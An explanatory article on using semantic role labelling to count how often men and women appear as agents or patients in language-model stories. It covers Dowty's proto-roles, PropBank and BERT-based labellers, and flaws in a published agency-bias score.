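# Who acts and who is acted upon: semantic role labelling as a measure of gender in language model text

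## What are agents and patients, and why count them by gender?

Semantic role labelling automatically finds, for each verb in a text, who does the action (the agent) and who or what undergoes it (the patient). Researchers have applied it to stories and other text from language models, programs such as GPT-4 that write by predicting one word after another, to see whether men are agents more often than women are. They submit the same prompt, such as a request for a short story about two colleagues, to the model many times. The model picks its words partly at random, so each run gives a different story, and the many short outputs together provide enough text for counting.

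### One event, three sentences

Here is one event in three versions:

- Alice saw Bob.
- Bob was seen by Alice.
- Bob was seen.

The grammatical subject is Alice in the first sentence and Bob in the other two, but the event stays the same throughout. Alice does the seeing in the first two sentences. In the last one she has dropped out, though somebody still saw Bob. A count of subjects would give Bob two and Alice one. A count of doers gives Alice two and Bob none, which is a much better account of what went on, and this is why researchers bother with roles when subjects would be far easier to find. (The short passive, "Bob was seen", stays awkward for any count, since it has an undergoer and no doer to set beside him.)

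A semantic role is the part a participant plays in the event or situation a verb describes. The agent causes the event. The patient undergoes it and, in the strict sense of the term, is changed by it, like the car in "Alice crushed the car". A theme is the thing that moves or that the situation concerns, and it does not necessarily change, like the book in "Alice gave Bob a book". An experiencer perceives or feels something, like Alice in "Alice feared the dog".

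Attempts to list such roles go back to the Sanskrit grammarian Pāṇini, as the linguist Beth Levin notes in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'* (2019). The modern versions date from the 1960s. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Studies in Lexical Relations*, Gruber (1965) used "theme" for whatever a sentence presents as moving, in a broad sense of motion. The ball is the theme of "The ball rolled down the hill", and the coach is the theme of "The coach turned into a pumpkin". Three years later, Charles Fillmore's "The Case for Case" proposed a short list of roles that he expected to find in every language. One was the "agentive", the typically animate instigator of the action.

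"John bought a book from Bill" and "Bill sold a book to John" describe the same transfer, but Gruber denied that they mean quite the same thing, because John willed the action in the first and Bill in the second. Swapping "buy" for "sell" therefore changes who the agent is, whereas turning a sentence from active to passive does not. So a count of agents partly reflects how a writer chose to describe an event, as well as what happened in it.

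### Dowty's clusters

Researchers have not agreed on a list of roles. Rissman and Majid (2019), in *Thematic roles*, a review of the psychological evidence, take it as given that no one can define the individual roles by necessary and sufficient conditions. For the instrument role, they challenge readers to say what a spoon for eating custard, a train to Amsterdam and a bomb blast that destroys a factory have in common.

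In 1991 the linguist David Dowty proposed a way round the problem. He gave up on sharp definitions and treated agent and patient as two clusters of properties, which he called Proto-Agent and Proto-Patient. A participant can have all of the properties in a cluster, or some, or none. The properties that count are those which follow from the verb's meaning alone, whatever the context. Levin sets out both lists, here in plainer words:

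| Proto-Agent | Proto-Patient |
|---|---|
| takes part by choice | undergoes a change of state |
| is aware of something, or perceives it | marks the event's progress by its own extent |
| causes an event, or a change in another participant | feels the causal effect of another participant |
| moves relative to another participant | stays still relative to another's movement |
| (exists independently of the event) | (does not exist independently of the event, or at all) |

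Dowty put the last pair in brackets because he was unsure that it belonged. The oddest entry is about progress, and he called it the "incremental theme". When someone mows a lawn, the mown part shows how far the mowing has got.

The subject of "assassinate" must have every property in the left-hand column, so an assassin is clearly an agent. The subject of "see" must have far fewer of them. A person who sees something is aware of it, but may not have chosen to see it and causes nothing by seeing it, so linguists often call that person an experiencer. Alice, in the opening example, is therefore an agent only in a loose sense, and Bob is hardly a patient, since being seen does nothing to him. Most automatic systems still give Alice the same label as the assassin, ARG0.

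Dowty wanted the clusters to predict grammar. Under his rule, the participant of a transitive verb with more Proto-Agent properties becomes the subject, and the one with more Proto-Patient properties becomes the object. When the two participants are about equal in these properties, a language may make either one the subject. In English, "Anna fears the dog" and "The dog frightens Anna" can describe the same situation. If "frighten" means causing a fright, Anna has some properties of both clusters, because she is aware of the dog and also undergoes a change.

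His treatment of verbs like "hug" is more directly relevant to stories about men and women. In "Kim and Sandy hugged", both of them chose to. In "Kim hugged Sandy", we can be sure only that Kim chose to, and Sandy may have just stood there. A writer who prefers "he hugged her" to "they hugged" turns one of two willing participants into the undergoer. If the writer does this often enough, always with the same gender as the undergoer, a count of roles can detect the difference.

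Other linguists have found many faults in Dowty's scheme. The properties overlap (nobody can choose to do something without being aware), and Dowty himself suspected that causing matters more than the rest. Anthony Davis and Jean-Pierre Koenig argued that a participant who causes something always becomes the subject, whatever other properties the participants have. These criticisms hardly affect the counting of agents, but it does matter that Dowty treats agency as a matter of degree and never calls any participant "the agent". A program that labels text has to give each phrase a single label, so a tally of its labels gives the assassin and the onlooker one point each. Levin also describes a large project in which Reisinger and colleagues annotated real text for each of Dowty's properties separately. A few combinations of properties were very common, but the great majority appeared only a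 handful of times, so a short list of labels is bound to fit many verbs badly.

There is evidence that agent and patient are categories in people's minds as well as tools for linguists. Rissman and Majid describe an experiment in which Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell showed adults a scene, such as a girl pushing a boy, for as little as 37 milliseconds. People could still say, more often than chance, whether the boy was doing the action. In a follow-up, viewers only had to locate a person of a given gender or shirt colour, so roles were irrelevant to the task. They were still slower when the person they were looking for had switched from agent to patient, or back, since the previous scene. Rissman and Majid conclude that people have general categories of agent and patient and are universally inclined to tell the two apart. They find the case for instruments much weaker.

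Readers also infer these properties from grammar. In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), Edward Kako asked people to rate the participants in transitive sentences on Dowty's properties. They rated grammatical subjects as more agent-like and objects as more patient-like, even in sentences with nonsense words, such as "The rom mecked the zarg". It's therefore at least plausible that a steady pattern in who appears as the subject leaves readers with some impression of those people. Kako's ratings cover only single sentences, though, and do not show that readers carry such an impression from one story to the next.

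### Why gender

The association of men with activity and women with passivity is very old. In *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)*, the sociologist Stuhler (2024) counts who acts on whom in novels. He notes the association in Aristotle, Rousseau and Freud, and credits Simone de Beauvoir's critique of them with making it widely understood that the association comes from culture and can change. In film theory, the best-known version is Laura Mulvey's "male gaze". Mulvey argued that the camera tends to take the position of a man looking, and that the woman on screen is there for him to look at, a condition she called "to-be-looked-at-ness".

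Mulvey's example shows that critics and linguists distinguish agents from patients somewhat differently. For Mulvey, the person who looks holds the active position. By Dowty's list, the looker in "He saw her" has very few of an agent's properties. A program that labels the looker as the agent therefore fits Mulvey's account better than Dowty's. Stuhler defends a similar choice in his own work, which counts "A loves B" and "A believes B" alongside "A kisses B". He argues that verbs of thought and feeling convey the perspective from which a story is told.

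In psychology, "agency" means the pursuit of one's own goals, and it is one of two basic themes in how people see themselves and others. The other is "communion", the pursuit of relationships. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, a comparison of software for writing job advertisements, traces the pair to the psychologist David Bakan. In the usual stereotype, men take charge and women care for others. The stereotype is also a norm for how people should behave. *Is what's unexpected undesirable?*, a paper on reactions to people who break it, reports that in earlier research, raters judged self-promoting women less likable and less hirable than equally qualified men who behaved the same way.

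There is good evidence that the belief about agency has lasted. *Gender stereotypes have changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2019) combined 16 nationally representative US opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents. The polls asked whether traits were truer of women, truer of men or equally true of both. Over time, more people came to see the sexes as equally competent, and women's perceived lead in communion grew. Men's perceived lead in agency, which the polls measured with words such as "ambitious" and "courageous", did not change.

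Even within psychology, however, "agency" covers several traits. Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, split it into assertiveness, independence, competence at getting things done and competence at leading, and had 628 Americans rate men, women or themselves on each. Male raters generally described women as less agentic than men. Female raters described women as less assertive but just as independent and just as competent at leading. Neither group saw a difference in competence at getting things done. The raters were volunteers from an online work platform, so the exact pattern may not hold for the whole country. As in the polls, though, belief in a gap in competence has faded while belief in a gap in assertiveness has not.

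### Three things called agency

These literatures use one word for at least three different things, and a study of model text can measure any of them.

One sense of agency is filling the agent role, which means being the participant whom a sentence presents as bringing the event about. This is a relation between participants, and semantic role labelling measures it directly, though roughly. A character can fill the role many times without doing anything impressive. Paul is the agent in both "Paul obeyed Maria" and "Paul begged Maria for help".

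Agency can also mean performing a forceful kind of action. "Paul thanked Maria" and "Paul dragged Maria" have the same roles, but the second gives Paul more power over events. Stuhler notes that verbs vary in how much agency they project onto their subjects. To capture this difference, a researcher needs more information about each verb than the role labels provide, such as a score for the force it implies.

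In the last sense, which psychologists use, agency means being described as assertive. "Maria was ambitious and afraid of nobody" describes Maria as high in agency without showing her acting on anyone. Researchers usually look for this kind of agency with word lists. Studies of job advertisements, for instance, count terms that suggest dominance or competitiveness, and *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* cites work that found more of these terms in advertisements for male-dominated jobs.

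The two measures can give opposite results for the same sentence. In "The kidnappers seized Maria, an ambitious lawyer who was afraid of nobody", Maria would score high on a list of assertive words, but a count of roles would record her as a patient. A story full of such sentences could look progressive by the word list and traditional by the count of roles. Conversely, women who are always asking, thanking and obeying would often be counted as agents, though nobody would call them powerful.

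## How does a program find agents and patients in a sentence?

To count roles across thousands of stories, researchers need a program that assigns them, and the program must have a fixed set of labels. For English, the labels usually come from PropBank, which Martha Palmer, Daniel Gildea and Paul Kingsbury presented in 2005. PropBank has two parts: a large collection of real sentences in which people labelled each verb's participants by hand, and a dictionary of verbs that defines the labels.

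### Numbered roles

The makers of PropBank did without a general list of roles. Their dictionary has a separate entry for each sense of each verb, and the entry numbers the participants of that verb alone:

| Verb | ARG0 | ARG1 | ARG2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy | buyer | thing bought | seller |
| sell | seller | thing sold | buyer |
| give | giver | thing given | recipient |
| leave (in a will) | giver | thing left | recipient |

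ARG0 is normally the participant most like Dowty's Proto-Agent, and ARG1 the one most like his Proto-Patient. These two labels therefore mean roughly the same thing across verbs, but the meanings of the higher-numbered labels vary. ARG2, for example, is the seller for "buy" and the buyer for "sell". Details such as time, place and manner have separate labels that are the same for every verb.

A count of ARG0 and ARG1 alone leaves some people out. In "Alice gave Bob a book", the book is ARG1 and Bob is ARG2, so Bob is not counted. ARG1 is also a broader category than "patient". Shi and Lin (2019), in *Simple BERT Models for Relation Extraction and Semantic Role Labeling*, give the example "Barack Obama went to Paris", where Obama is ARG1, the entity in motion, and there is no ARG0, though he presumably went of his own accord. A study that treats every ARG1 as a patient will therefore record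 some active people as passive.

### Labelling one sentence

Shi and Lin also built the labeller that researchers have used to study gender, usually in a version from AllenNLP, a free software library made by the Allen Institute for AI. The labeller uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google trained BERT to predict missing words from the words on both sides. Shi and Lin trained it further on sentences that already had PropBank labels, a step known as fine-tuning. Earlier labellers had relied on a separate grammatical analysis of the sentence. Shi and Lin found that, without this analysis, BERT matched or beat the best single systems.

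Take the sentence "The young doctor was thanked by Paul and left the room." The labeller handles one verb at a time:

1. Choose a verb, say "thanked".
2. Mark it. Shi and Lin give BERT the whole sentence followed by the chosen verb on its own, and add a signal to each word showing whether it is that verb.
3. Tag every word. BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence, and a small network uses the numbers to choose a tag. A tag starting with B marks the beginning of a phrase that fills a role, I marks a word inside the phrase, and O marks a word outside every role.
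4. Join each B to the I tags that follow it, and read off the phrases.
5. Go back to the start with the next verb.

Here are the correct tags for "thanked" and "left":

| Word | Tag for "thanked" | Tag for "left" |
|---|---|---|
| The | B-ARG1 | B-ARG0 |
| young | I-ARG1 | I-ARG0 |
| doctor | I-ARG1 | I-ARG0 |
| was | O | O |
| thanked | B-V | O |
| by | B-ARG0 | O |
| Paul | I-ARG0 | O |
| and | O | O |
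| left | O | B-V |
| the | O | B-ARG1 |
| room | O | I-ARG1 |

The doctor is the patient of the thanking and the agent of the leaving, and so gets one point for each role. The passive doesn't cause an error here, because the labeller has learned from many examples that a phrase with "by" after a passive verb is often the ARG0.

The AllenNLP version is simpler still. As the documentation in AllenNLP's *srl_bert* explains, it puts a single layer of weights on top of BERT, which gives every word a probability for every tag. Choosing the likeliest tag for each word separately could produce nonsense, such as an I-ARG0 with no beginning. The program therefore looks for the best legal sequence. If p₁(t₁) is the probability of tag t₁ for the first word, and so on, it picks the tags that maximise

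log p₁(t₁) + log p₂(t₂) + … + log pₙ(tₙ)

under the rule that I-ARG0 can follow only B-ARG0 or another I-ARG0, and likewise for the other roles. A standard method, the Viterbi algorithm, finds this sequence without trying them all. There are no other rules, so the program can in principle find two separate ARG0 phrases for one verb. It also leaves out a step that Shi and Lin treat as part of the full task, which is to decide the sense of each verb. The output has the same labels for leaving a room and leaving a fortune, and a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to look at the words.

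### Which words count as verbs

The standard tests of role labelling come with the verbs already marked. A story written by GPT-4 does not, so AllenNLP first runs a part-of-speech tagger, a program that sorts words into nouns, verbs and so on. AllenNLP's documentation for this step, *srl*, lists a small English model as the default and shows that the output has one set of role tags for each verb found. An event expressed as a noun, as in "Maria's rescue of Paul", gets no set of tags, so it adds nothing to Maria's or Paul's score.

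Forms of "be" are harder to handle. AllenNLP's *Changelog* records that version 1.3.0, from December 2020, corrected the labeller to treat English auxiliary verbs as verbs. Taggers of this kind usually class "is" and "was" as auxiliaries even when they are the only verb in the sentence, so current versions should include them, while some earlier ones probably skipped them. This makes no difference in the sentence about the doctor, where "was" only helps to form the passive and a correct labeller finds no participants for it. But in "Maria was tired", PropBank's entry for "be" makes Maria the ARG1, so one version of the software would record her as a patient and another would record nothing. Such sentences are very common in fiction, so a study needs to report which version it used and whether it excluded forms of "be".

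The software is no longer maintained. AllenNLP announced that it would add no features and would fix bugs only until 16 December 2022. The last release of the package that contains the role labeller dates from October of that year, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its code as archived. Researchers can still run it, but they must repair any faults they find themselves. The changelog lists one earlier bug, introduced in version 1.0 in June 2020 and fixed by that September, that kept the role labeller from reproducing its original result.

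### How often the labels are right

Researchers test a labeller on sentences that people have already labelled, and they report three numbers. Precision is the share of the program's labelled phrases that are correct. Recall is the share of the human-labelled phrases that the program found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the human annotators marked ten phrases and the program marks eight, six of them correctly, precision is 75% (six of eight) and recall is 60% (six of ten). F1 is then 66.7, by custom written without the per cent sign. F1 is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a program can't get a high score by marking almost everything or by marking only the easiest phrases.

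The test sets come from competitions on language tasks run by the CoNLL conference, and their names include the year of the competition. The larger version of Shi and Lin's labeller reached an F1 of 88.8 on the CoNLL-2005 set of *Wall Street Journal* articles, but 82.0 on the Brown test. The Brown score matters more for the study of stories because the passages are general fiction, published in the United States in 1961. About 18 in every 100 phrases that the program marked in the Brown passages were wrong in some way, and it missed about 18 in every 100 that the annotators had marked.

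These figures are too low in one respect for a count of agents and patients, because a phrase is scored as correct only if the label and both ends of the phrase match exactly. A program that marks "young doctor" where the annotators marked "the young doctor" loses points for both precision and recall, even though a count by gender would come out the same. The figures are also too high in one respect, because the program did not have to find the verbs. None of the test sets contains text by a language model. GPT-4's prose may be easier to label than fiction from 1961, since it is usually tidy and grammatical, but researchers can only find out by checking a sample of their own stories by hand.

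A labeller can make mistakes even on simple sentences. Lent and Søgaard (2021), in *Common Sense Bias in Semantic Role Labeling*, tested Shi and Lin's labeller on three-word sentences such as "Mary babysat Tom", in which the first word is the ARG0 and the last is the ARG1. They used six verbs that normally take people as both subject and object, including "comb" and "elbow". The labeller got 7.7% of the sentences wrong when they used personal names, and 31% wrong when they used random plural nouns, as in "apples babysat oranges", although the grammar was just as simple. A much older labeller from 2009, built on explicit grammatical analysis, made more errors on names (15.8%), but its error rate was only slightly higher on random nouns (18.8%).

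Lent and Søgaard conclude that the BERT labeller relies partly on what usually happens in the world, and that this leads to errors when a sentence describes something unlikely. For stories about human colleagues, this reliance mostly helps. Their six verbs are too unusual for 7.7% to be an estimate for ordinary prose, and they did not compare men's names with women's. A gender study would need that comparison, because a difference in errors between the two can create a gap or hide one.

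### Language models as labellers

AllenNLP is no longer maintained, so an obvious alternative is to ask a modern language model to label the roles. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* with Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. They gave it the PropBank entries for the verbs, asked it to copy out each sentence with tags around the participants, and then let it correct its answer. They ran the model both frozen (as Meta released it) and fine-tuned on labelled sentences. Li and colleagues also list a 2023 result from Sun and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT the verb and labelled examples similar to the sentence.

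These are the F1 scores when the program knows where the verbs are, leaving aside the choice of verb sense:

| Labeller | CoNLL-2009, news | CoNLL-2009, Brown | CoNLL-2012, mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Lin, larger BERT | 90.3 | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| ChatGPT with similar examples | 84.8 | not reported | 82.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 91.89 | 86.05 | 88.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, frozen | 4.43 | 5.58 | 18.91 |

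(The CoNLL-2009 scores are a little higher than those for CoNLL-2005 partly because the task is different. The program has to find only the main word of each phrase, which in "played by Kim Cattrall" is "by". And the precision and recall that Li and colleagues print for the Brown test imply an F1 of 86.26, not 86.05. They report medians of three runs, which may be why the numbers don't quite fit.)

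The fine-tuned Llama, a model many times the size of BERT, scores between one and three points higher than Shi and Lin's system did six years earlier. A 2021 system that added grammatical analysis to a close relative of BERT still scores slightly higher than the fine-tuned Llama on news (92.83) and mixed text (88.59). Every system with a usable score on both fiction and news does worse on fiction. Scores fall further when the program has to find the verbs itself, as it must in a real study. The fine-tuned Llama then drops from 86.05 to 81.14 on the Brown passages and from 91.89 to 89.07 on news.

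The frozen model scored very poorly, even though it had the same dictionary entries and the same chance to correct itself. Results on a Chinese test set, for which Li and colleagues used a different model of similar size, show how much fine-tuning matters. There the frozen model scored 3.39 with all the aids, while the fine-tuned model scored 80.39 with none of them and 88.31 with all of them. Even so, a language model can label roles without special training. In 2023, ChatGPT came within four points of Shi and Lin's score on mixed text with only good examples in its prompt. Llama 3 8B is a small model by the standards of 2026, so its frozen scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do. But they do show that a model that writes fluent English can be very bad at marking roles in PropBank's format, so a researcher who asks a model for ARG0 and ARG1 should check its answers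 against human labels before counting anything.

Part of the trouble may be the format, because a model could correctly identify who thanked whom and still put the tags in the wrong place. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, avoided this problem by feeding sentences to BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, none of them fine-tuned, and comparing the patterns of activity inside each model. One of their 94 starting sentences was "The lawyer saved the author". If a model's internal representation of a sentence depends mainly on who did what, the pattern for this sentence should be closer to that for "The author was saved by the lawyer" than to that for "The author saved the lawyer". In all four models, the sentence with the same grammar was closer, even though the lawyer and the author had swapped roles. When people rated the same kinds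 of pairs, they judged those with matching roles to be more similar.

The information might still be present somewhere in the model but masked by other information. To check, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical forms, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They then trained a simple classifier to decide, from the models' internal activity, whether two sentences had the same giver. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier mostly stayed below 60% when it used the hidden units, which hold a model's running representation of the text. It did somewhat better on average with the best layer, in GPT-2, but its accuracy there ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which grammatical forms the test used, so it had hardly learned a general rule.

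The classifier did much better with BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each word draws on each other word. It reached 79% with the best head, in which the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most of the 12 forms, wherever the two stood in the sentence. (The team looked at heads only in BERT, because the other models can't look ahead in a sentence.) So BERT picks up who did what to whom from guessing missing words, but this information only weakly influences its overall representation of a sentence. This fits the benchmark scores, because fine-tuning can draw on that information to produce a good labeller, even though BERT by itself is mostly sensitive to grammar.

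The study is only indirect evidence about using a current model as a labeller, because it covers older and smaller models and tested neither prompting nor fine-tuned labellers. Its choice of sentences is directly relevant, though. Denning and colleagues used only events in which either person could plausibly be the doer, because in ordinary text a reader can often guess the roles without any grammar. If a sentence mentions a boy, a ball and kicking, the boy did the kicking. Many sentences in the standard test sets probably allow the same shortcut. A story about two colleagues, one male and one female, often doesn't, since either can thank, interrupt or rescue the other. A labeller that relies on plausibility there might rely on the stereotype that the researcher wants to measure, and label the man as the rescuer because rescuers are usually men. Whichever labeller they use, researchers can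 easily check for this by swapping the names in a few hundred active and passive sentences and seeing whether the roles swap too.

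## How do role labels become a score for men and women?

A role labeller can mark "Paul" as the ARG0 of "thanked", but its output doesn't show that Paul is a man. Researchers have to add the genders themselves, then decide what to count and how to turn the counts into one number. In *Reflecting the Male Gaze*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2024) describe a method in enough detail for another team to follow. They designed it for novels, mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but suggest that it could also work on generated text.

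### Finding the men and women

The recipe has five steps:

1. Find the names. The free software library spaCy includes a program that picks out the names of people, places and organisations. Luo and colleagues keep every person's name that occurs at least three times in the text.
2. Check for titles. A name that follows "Mrs.", "Miss" or "Madame" counts as female, and one that follows "Mr.", "Sir" or "Monsieur" counts as male.
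3. Check the pronouns. Every other name goes through coreference resolution, which works out which names, nouns and pronouns refer to the same person. If the program links a name to more cases of "she", "her" and "herself" than of "he", "him" and "himself", the name counts as female, and the other way round. A name that still has no gender drops out.
4. Add common words. A fixed list supplies gendered nouns and pronouns, from "she" and "husband" to "abbess" and "wizard".
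5. Label the roles and match. Shi and Lin's labeller marks the ARG0 and ARG1 of every verb, and the team keeps a marked phrase if it satisfies at least one of four rules.

These are the rules, with "gendered word" standing for any name or common word from the first four steps:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase is a name from steps 1 to 3 | "Alice" |
| The whole phrase is a word on the fixed list | "she" |
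| The last word is a gendered word, and all the gendered words in the phrase agree | "the old queen" |
| The last word is a surname that has occurred after a title, the phrase contains a gendered word, and all its gendered words agree | "Miss Bennet" |

The third rule also covers passives. In "The doctor was thanked by Paul", the ARG0 is "by Paul", which ends in a name but doesn't match one exactly.

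Luo and colleagues checked the genders by hand in 10 of their novels and found that 98.2% were right. This suggests that steps 2 and 3 work well, at least for old novels, but they report no similar check of the roles or the matching. The genders may not be as accurate in stories about a modern office, because neither the titles nor the fixed list includes "Ms.", so the method would need nearby pronouns to identify "Ms. Chen" as a woman.

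The rules leave out many people. They exclude "the woman in the red coat" because the phrase ends in "coat". They also exclude "the young doctor", which has no gendered word, even if the next sentence calls her "she", because the recipe uses coreference only to find the gender of names. "I" is not on the list, so a first-person narrator hardly counts towards a novel's score. "Alice and Bob" is excluded because the names differ in gender, and "they" because it has no gender. As a result, a hug counts for both genders if the text has "he hugged her" but for neither if it has "they hugged".

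Omissions don't bias a comparison if the missing people are agents about as often as the ones who remain. But one omission affects men and women differently. The fixed list contains "her" but not "his", presumably because "her" is also the object in "Bob saw her". As a result, "his wife" passes the third rule as a woman, but the rule rejects "her husband" because it contains both a female and a male word. This lowers the men's score if novelists mostly write "her husband" when he is doing something, and raises it if they mostly write it when something is happening to him. Adding "his" to the list would treat the genders alike but would exclude "his wife" too. It would be better to look only at the main noun of the phrase, "husband" or "wife".

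Another way to assign gender is to follow each character through the whole text. In *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues (2023) used BookNLP, a program that groups all the mentions of a character, including pronouns. They took each character's gender from the pronouns in the group and from gendered words in the character's name, and labelled the remaining characters "unknown". Luo and colleagues adapted this method. An approach like this can identify the young doctor's gender from a pronoun elsewhere in the text, but if the program puts a "she" in the wrong group, everything that "she" does is attributed to the wrong character.

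The main study of model text, *SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026), is much less explicit. It analysed GPT-4 stories set in urban places such as kitchens and bus stops. The researchers extracted each ARG0 and ARG1 with AllenNLP's version of the labeller and write that these were "then mapped to gendered entities", but they give no matching rules and no formula for their "agency rate". They probably didn't follow Luo and colleagues' method exactly, because they asked for stories of at most 30 words, and few names occur three times in a story that short.

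### Alice and Bob, counted five ways

Luo and colleagues turn the matched phrases into two rates. For women, the rate is

female agentivity = female agents / (female agents + female patients)

and male agentivity is the same thing for men. The score for the text is then

agency bias = male agentivity / female agentivity − 1

The score is zero when men and women are agents at the same rate, and positive when men are agents at a higher rate.

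They illustrate this with a tiny story: "Alice saw Bob at the park. She waved to him and said, 'Hello ..." By their count, Bob occurs three times and is the agent once, so male agentivity is 1/3. Alice occurs twice and is the agent both times, so female agentivity is 2/2. Agency bias is therefore 1/3 − 1, or −0.67.

This method counts each mention once, however many verbs it goes with. "She" is the agent of both "waved" and "said" but adds only one to Alice's count, and the final "Bob" adds only one to his for "smiled" and "walked". In their conference slides, Luo and colleagues cut the "Hello!" from the story, and Alice's count stays at two out of two. But the labeller outputs pairs of a verb and a participant. If we count the pairs, Alice is the agent of "saw", "waved" and "said", while Bob is the patient of "saw" and the agent of "smiled" and "walked".

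Counting pairs is more practical when one mention has two roles, like the young doctor whom Paul thanked and who then left the room, because it records both. Counting mentions requires a rule for choosing between the two roles, and Luo and colleagues don't give one.

The published 1/3 also counts "him", whom Alice waves to, in Bob's total, but he is not a patient by PropBank's definitions. In the entry for "wave" in the University of Colorado's *Predicate* pages, the person waved at is ARG2 and the thing that moves, such as a flag, is ARG1. The hand-labelled sentences in the University of Rochester's *wave.01* follow the entry. In one, a man waves to Malcolm Forbes, who is labelled ARG2. (If Alice had waved Bob into a garage, he would have been ARG1, because PropBank treats directing someone by waving as a separate sense.) A correct labeller therefore produces no ARG1 for "waved to him",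 and this third mention of Bob should be left out of his total.

The published figure is right under another definition. In the main text, Luo and colleagues define agentivity as the probability that an entity appears as an agent, given its gender, which suggests dividing by all of Bob's mentions, whatever their role. Their appendix divides only by the ARG0 and ARG1 phrases. In this story, the two denominators give different answers, and so does the choice between mentions and pairs:

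| What is counted | Bob as agent | Alice as agent | Agency bias | Agency bias with the genders swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions, with "him" | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | −0.67 | +2.00 |
| Mentions, without "him" | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −0.50 | +1.00 |
| Pairs, with "him" | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 | −0.50 | +1.00 |
| Pairs, without "him" | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | −0.33 | +0.50 |
| Only verbs by which one of them acts on the other | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | −1.00 | no score |

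The last row counts only "saw", the one verb with Alice and Bob as its ARG0 and ARG1. (Stuhler's measure for novels works on a similar principle.) This count removes the points Bob gets for smiling and walking, which he doesn't do to anyone. A man who only sighs, smiles and sits down would have a male agentivity of 1 under the other counts, so a researcher who cares about power between people may prefer the stricter one. However, it excludes most verbs, and a short story may have none left to count.

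Applied strictly, the method gives the story no score. "Alice" occurs once and "Bob" twice, so neither name reaches the minimum of three. That leaves only "she" and "him", and because "him" is ARG2, there are no male agents or patients to divide by. Luo and colleagues meant the story as an illustration, and the minimum is harmless in a novel, but it would have to be dropped for stories of 30 words.

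Another option is to divide by agents instead of by gender, which gives the share of all agents who are men. In pairs, Bob is the agent of two verbs out of five, or 40%. This share is worth knowing, but it is a poor measure of who is active because it depends on how many men the story has as well as on what they do. If a text mentions men three times as often as women, men will make up 75% of the agents even when both genders have the same agentivity.

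### A lopsided ratio

Luo and colleagues mistakenly write that the −0.67 means women are 67% more likely than men to appear in the story as agents. Alice's rate is 1 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice is three times as likely as Bob to be the agent, or 200% more likely, while Bob is 67% less likely than Alice. The percentages differ because each uses a different person's rate as the base. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* gives the example that if one number is 25% larger than another, the second is 20% smaller than the first.

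The slip is easy to correct, but the formula itself is lopsided in the same way. If Alice and Bob trade places, so that he sees her and waves to her, the score becomes 3 − 1, or +2.0. The story is just as one-sided as before, but its score is three times as far from zero. Agency bias can't fall below −1 but has no upper limit, and it is undefined if the women in a text are never agents.

This matters most when a researcher averages the score over many texts. Take the original story and its mirror image. Together they treat men and women identically, but their average score is (−0.67 + 2.0)/2, or about +0.67. In general, if male agentivity divided by female agentivity is r in one text and 1/r in another, the average agency bias of the two is

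(r − 1)² / 2r

which is zero when r is 1 and positive for every other value. The errors on the two sides do not cancel out. They always push the mean towards a male advantage, simply because the men's rate is on top of the fraction. Put the women's rate on top and the same texts would seem to favour women.

For long texts the push is small. With r at 1.2, it is 0.017. In the 79 novels that Luo and colleagues scored, the scores varied so little that the push can hardly have been more than 0.015, against an average score of 0.067. The push is larger in short stories, because their rates are based on only a few mentions and vary more by chance. Suppose that every story has four mentions of a man and four of a woman, and that a coin toss decides whether each one is agent or patient. These stories have no gender bias, but one in sixteen will have no female agent and so no score, and the average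 agency bias of the others is +0.14. A researcher who generated ten thousand such stories would get almost exactly +0.14 and might mistake it for real bias.

The simplest fix is to add up the agents and patients across all the stories and compute one score from the totals, so that random variation mostly cancels out before the division. Pooling gives more weight to stories with more mentions, which makes sense for questions about the text as a whole but less sense for questions about a typical story.

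Another way to make the ratio symmetric is to take its logarithm. The natural logarithm of Bob's rate over Alice's is −1.10, and with the genders swapped it is +1.10. *Analyzing lognormal data* illustrates this symmetry by randomly doubling or halving a value of 10. The results, 20 and 5, are equally far from 10 on a logarithmic scale but not on an ordinary one. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, show that the log change is the only measure of relative change that is symmetric, adds up over successive changes, and is "normed", which in practice means that it agrees with the ordinary percentage when the change is small. Analysts in medical reviews also typically put ratios on a logarithmic scale, as Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023) note in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, which is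 a manual for reviews of medical trials.

Logarithms do not help with zeros, though, and in short stories zeros are common. Subtracting one rate from the other avoids them. The difference between male and female agentivity is −0.67 for the original story and +0.67 for its mirror image, and it exists whenever both genders occur. (It matches the published agency bias only because Alice's rate happens to be 1.)

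The difference has another advantage when both rates are high. Suppose that in a set of stories men are agents 90% of the time and patients 10%, while women are agents 80% of the time and patients 20%. Here are four measures of that gap, including the odds ratio, which Higgins and colleagues list alongside the ratio and the difference of rates. A group's odds of being an agent are the number of times they are agents divided by the number of times they are patients, so 9 to 1 for the men and 4 to 1 for the women.

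| Measure | Agents: men 90%, women 80% | With the genders swapped | Patients: men 10%, women 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio minus one (agency bias) | +0.13 | −0.11 | −0.50 |
| Log ratio | +0.12 | −0.12 | −0.69 |
| Difference of rates | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
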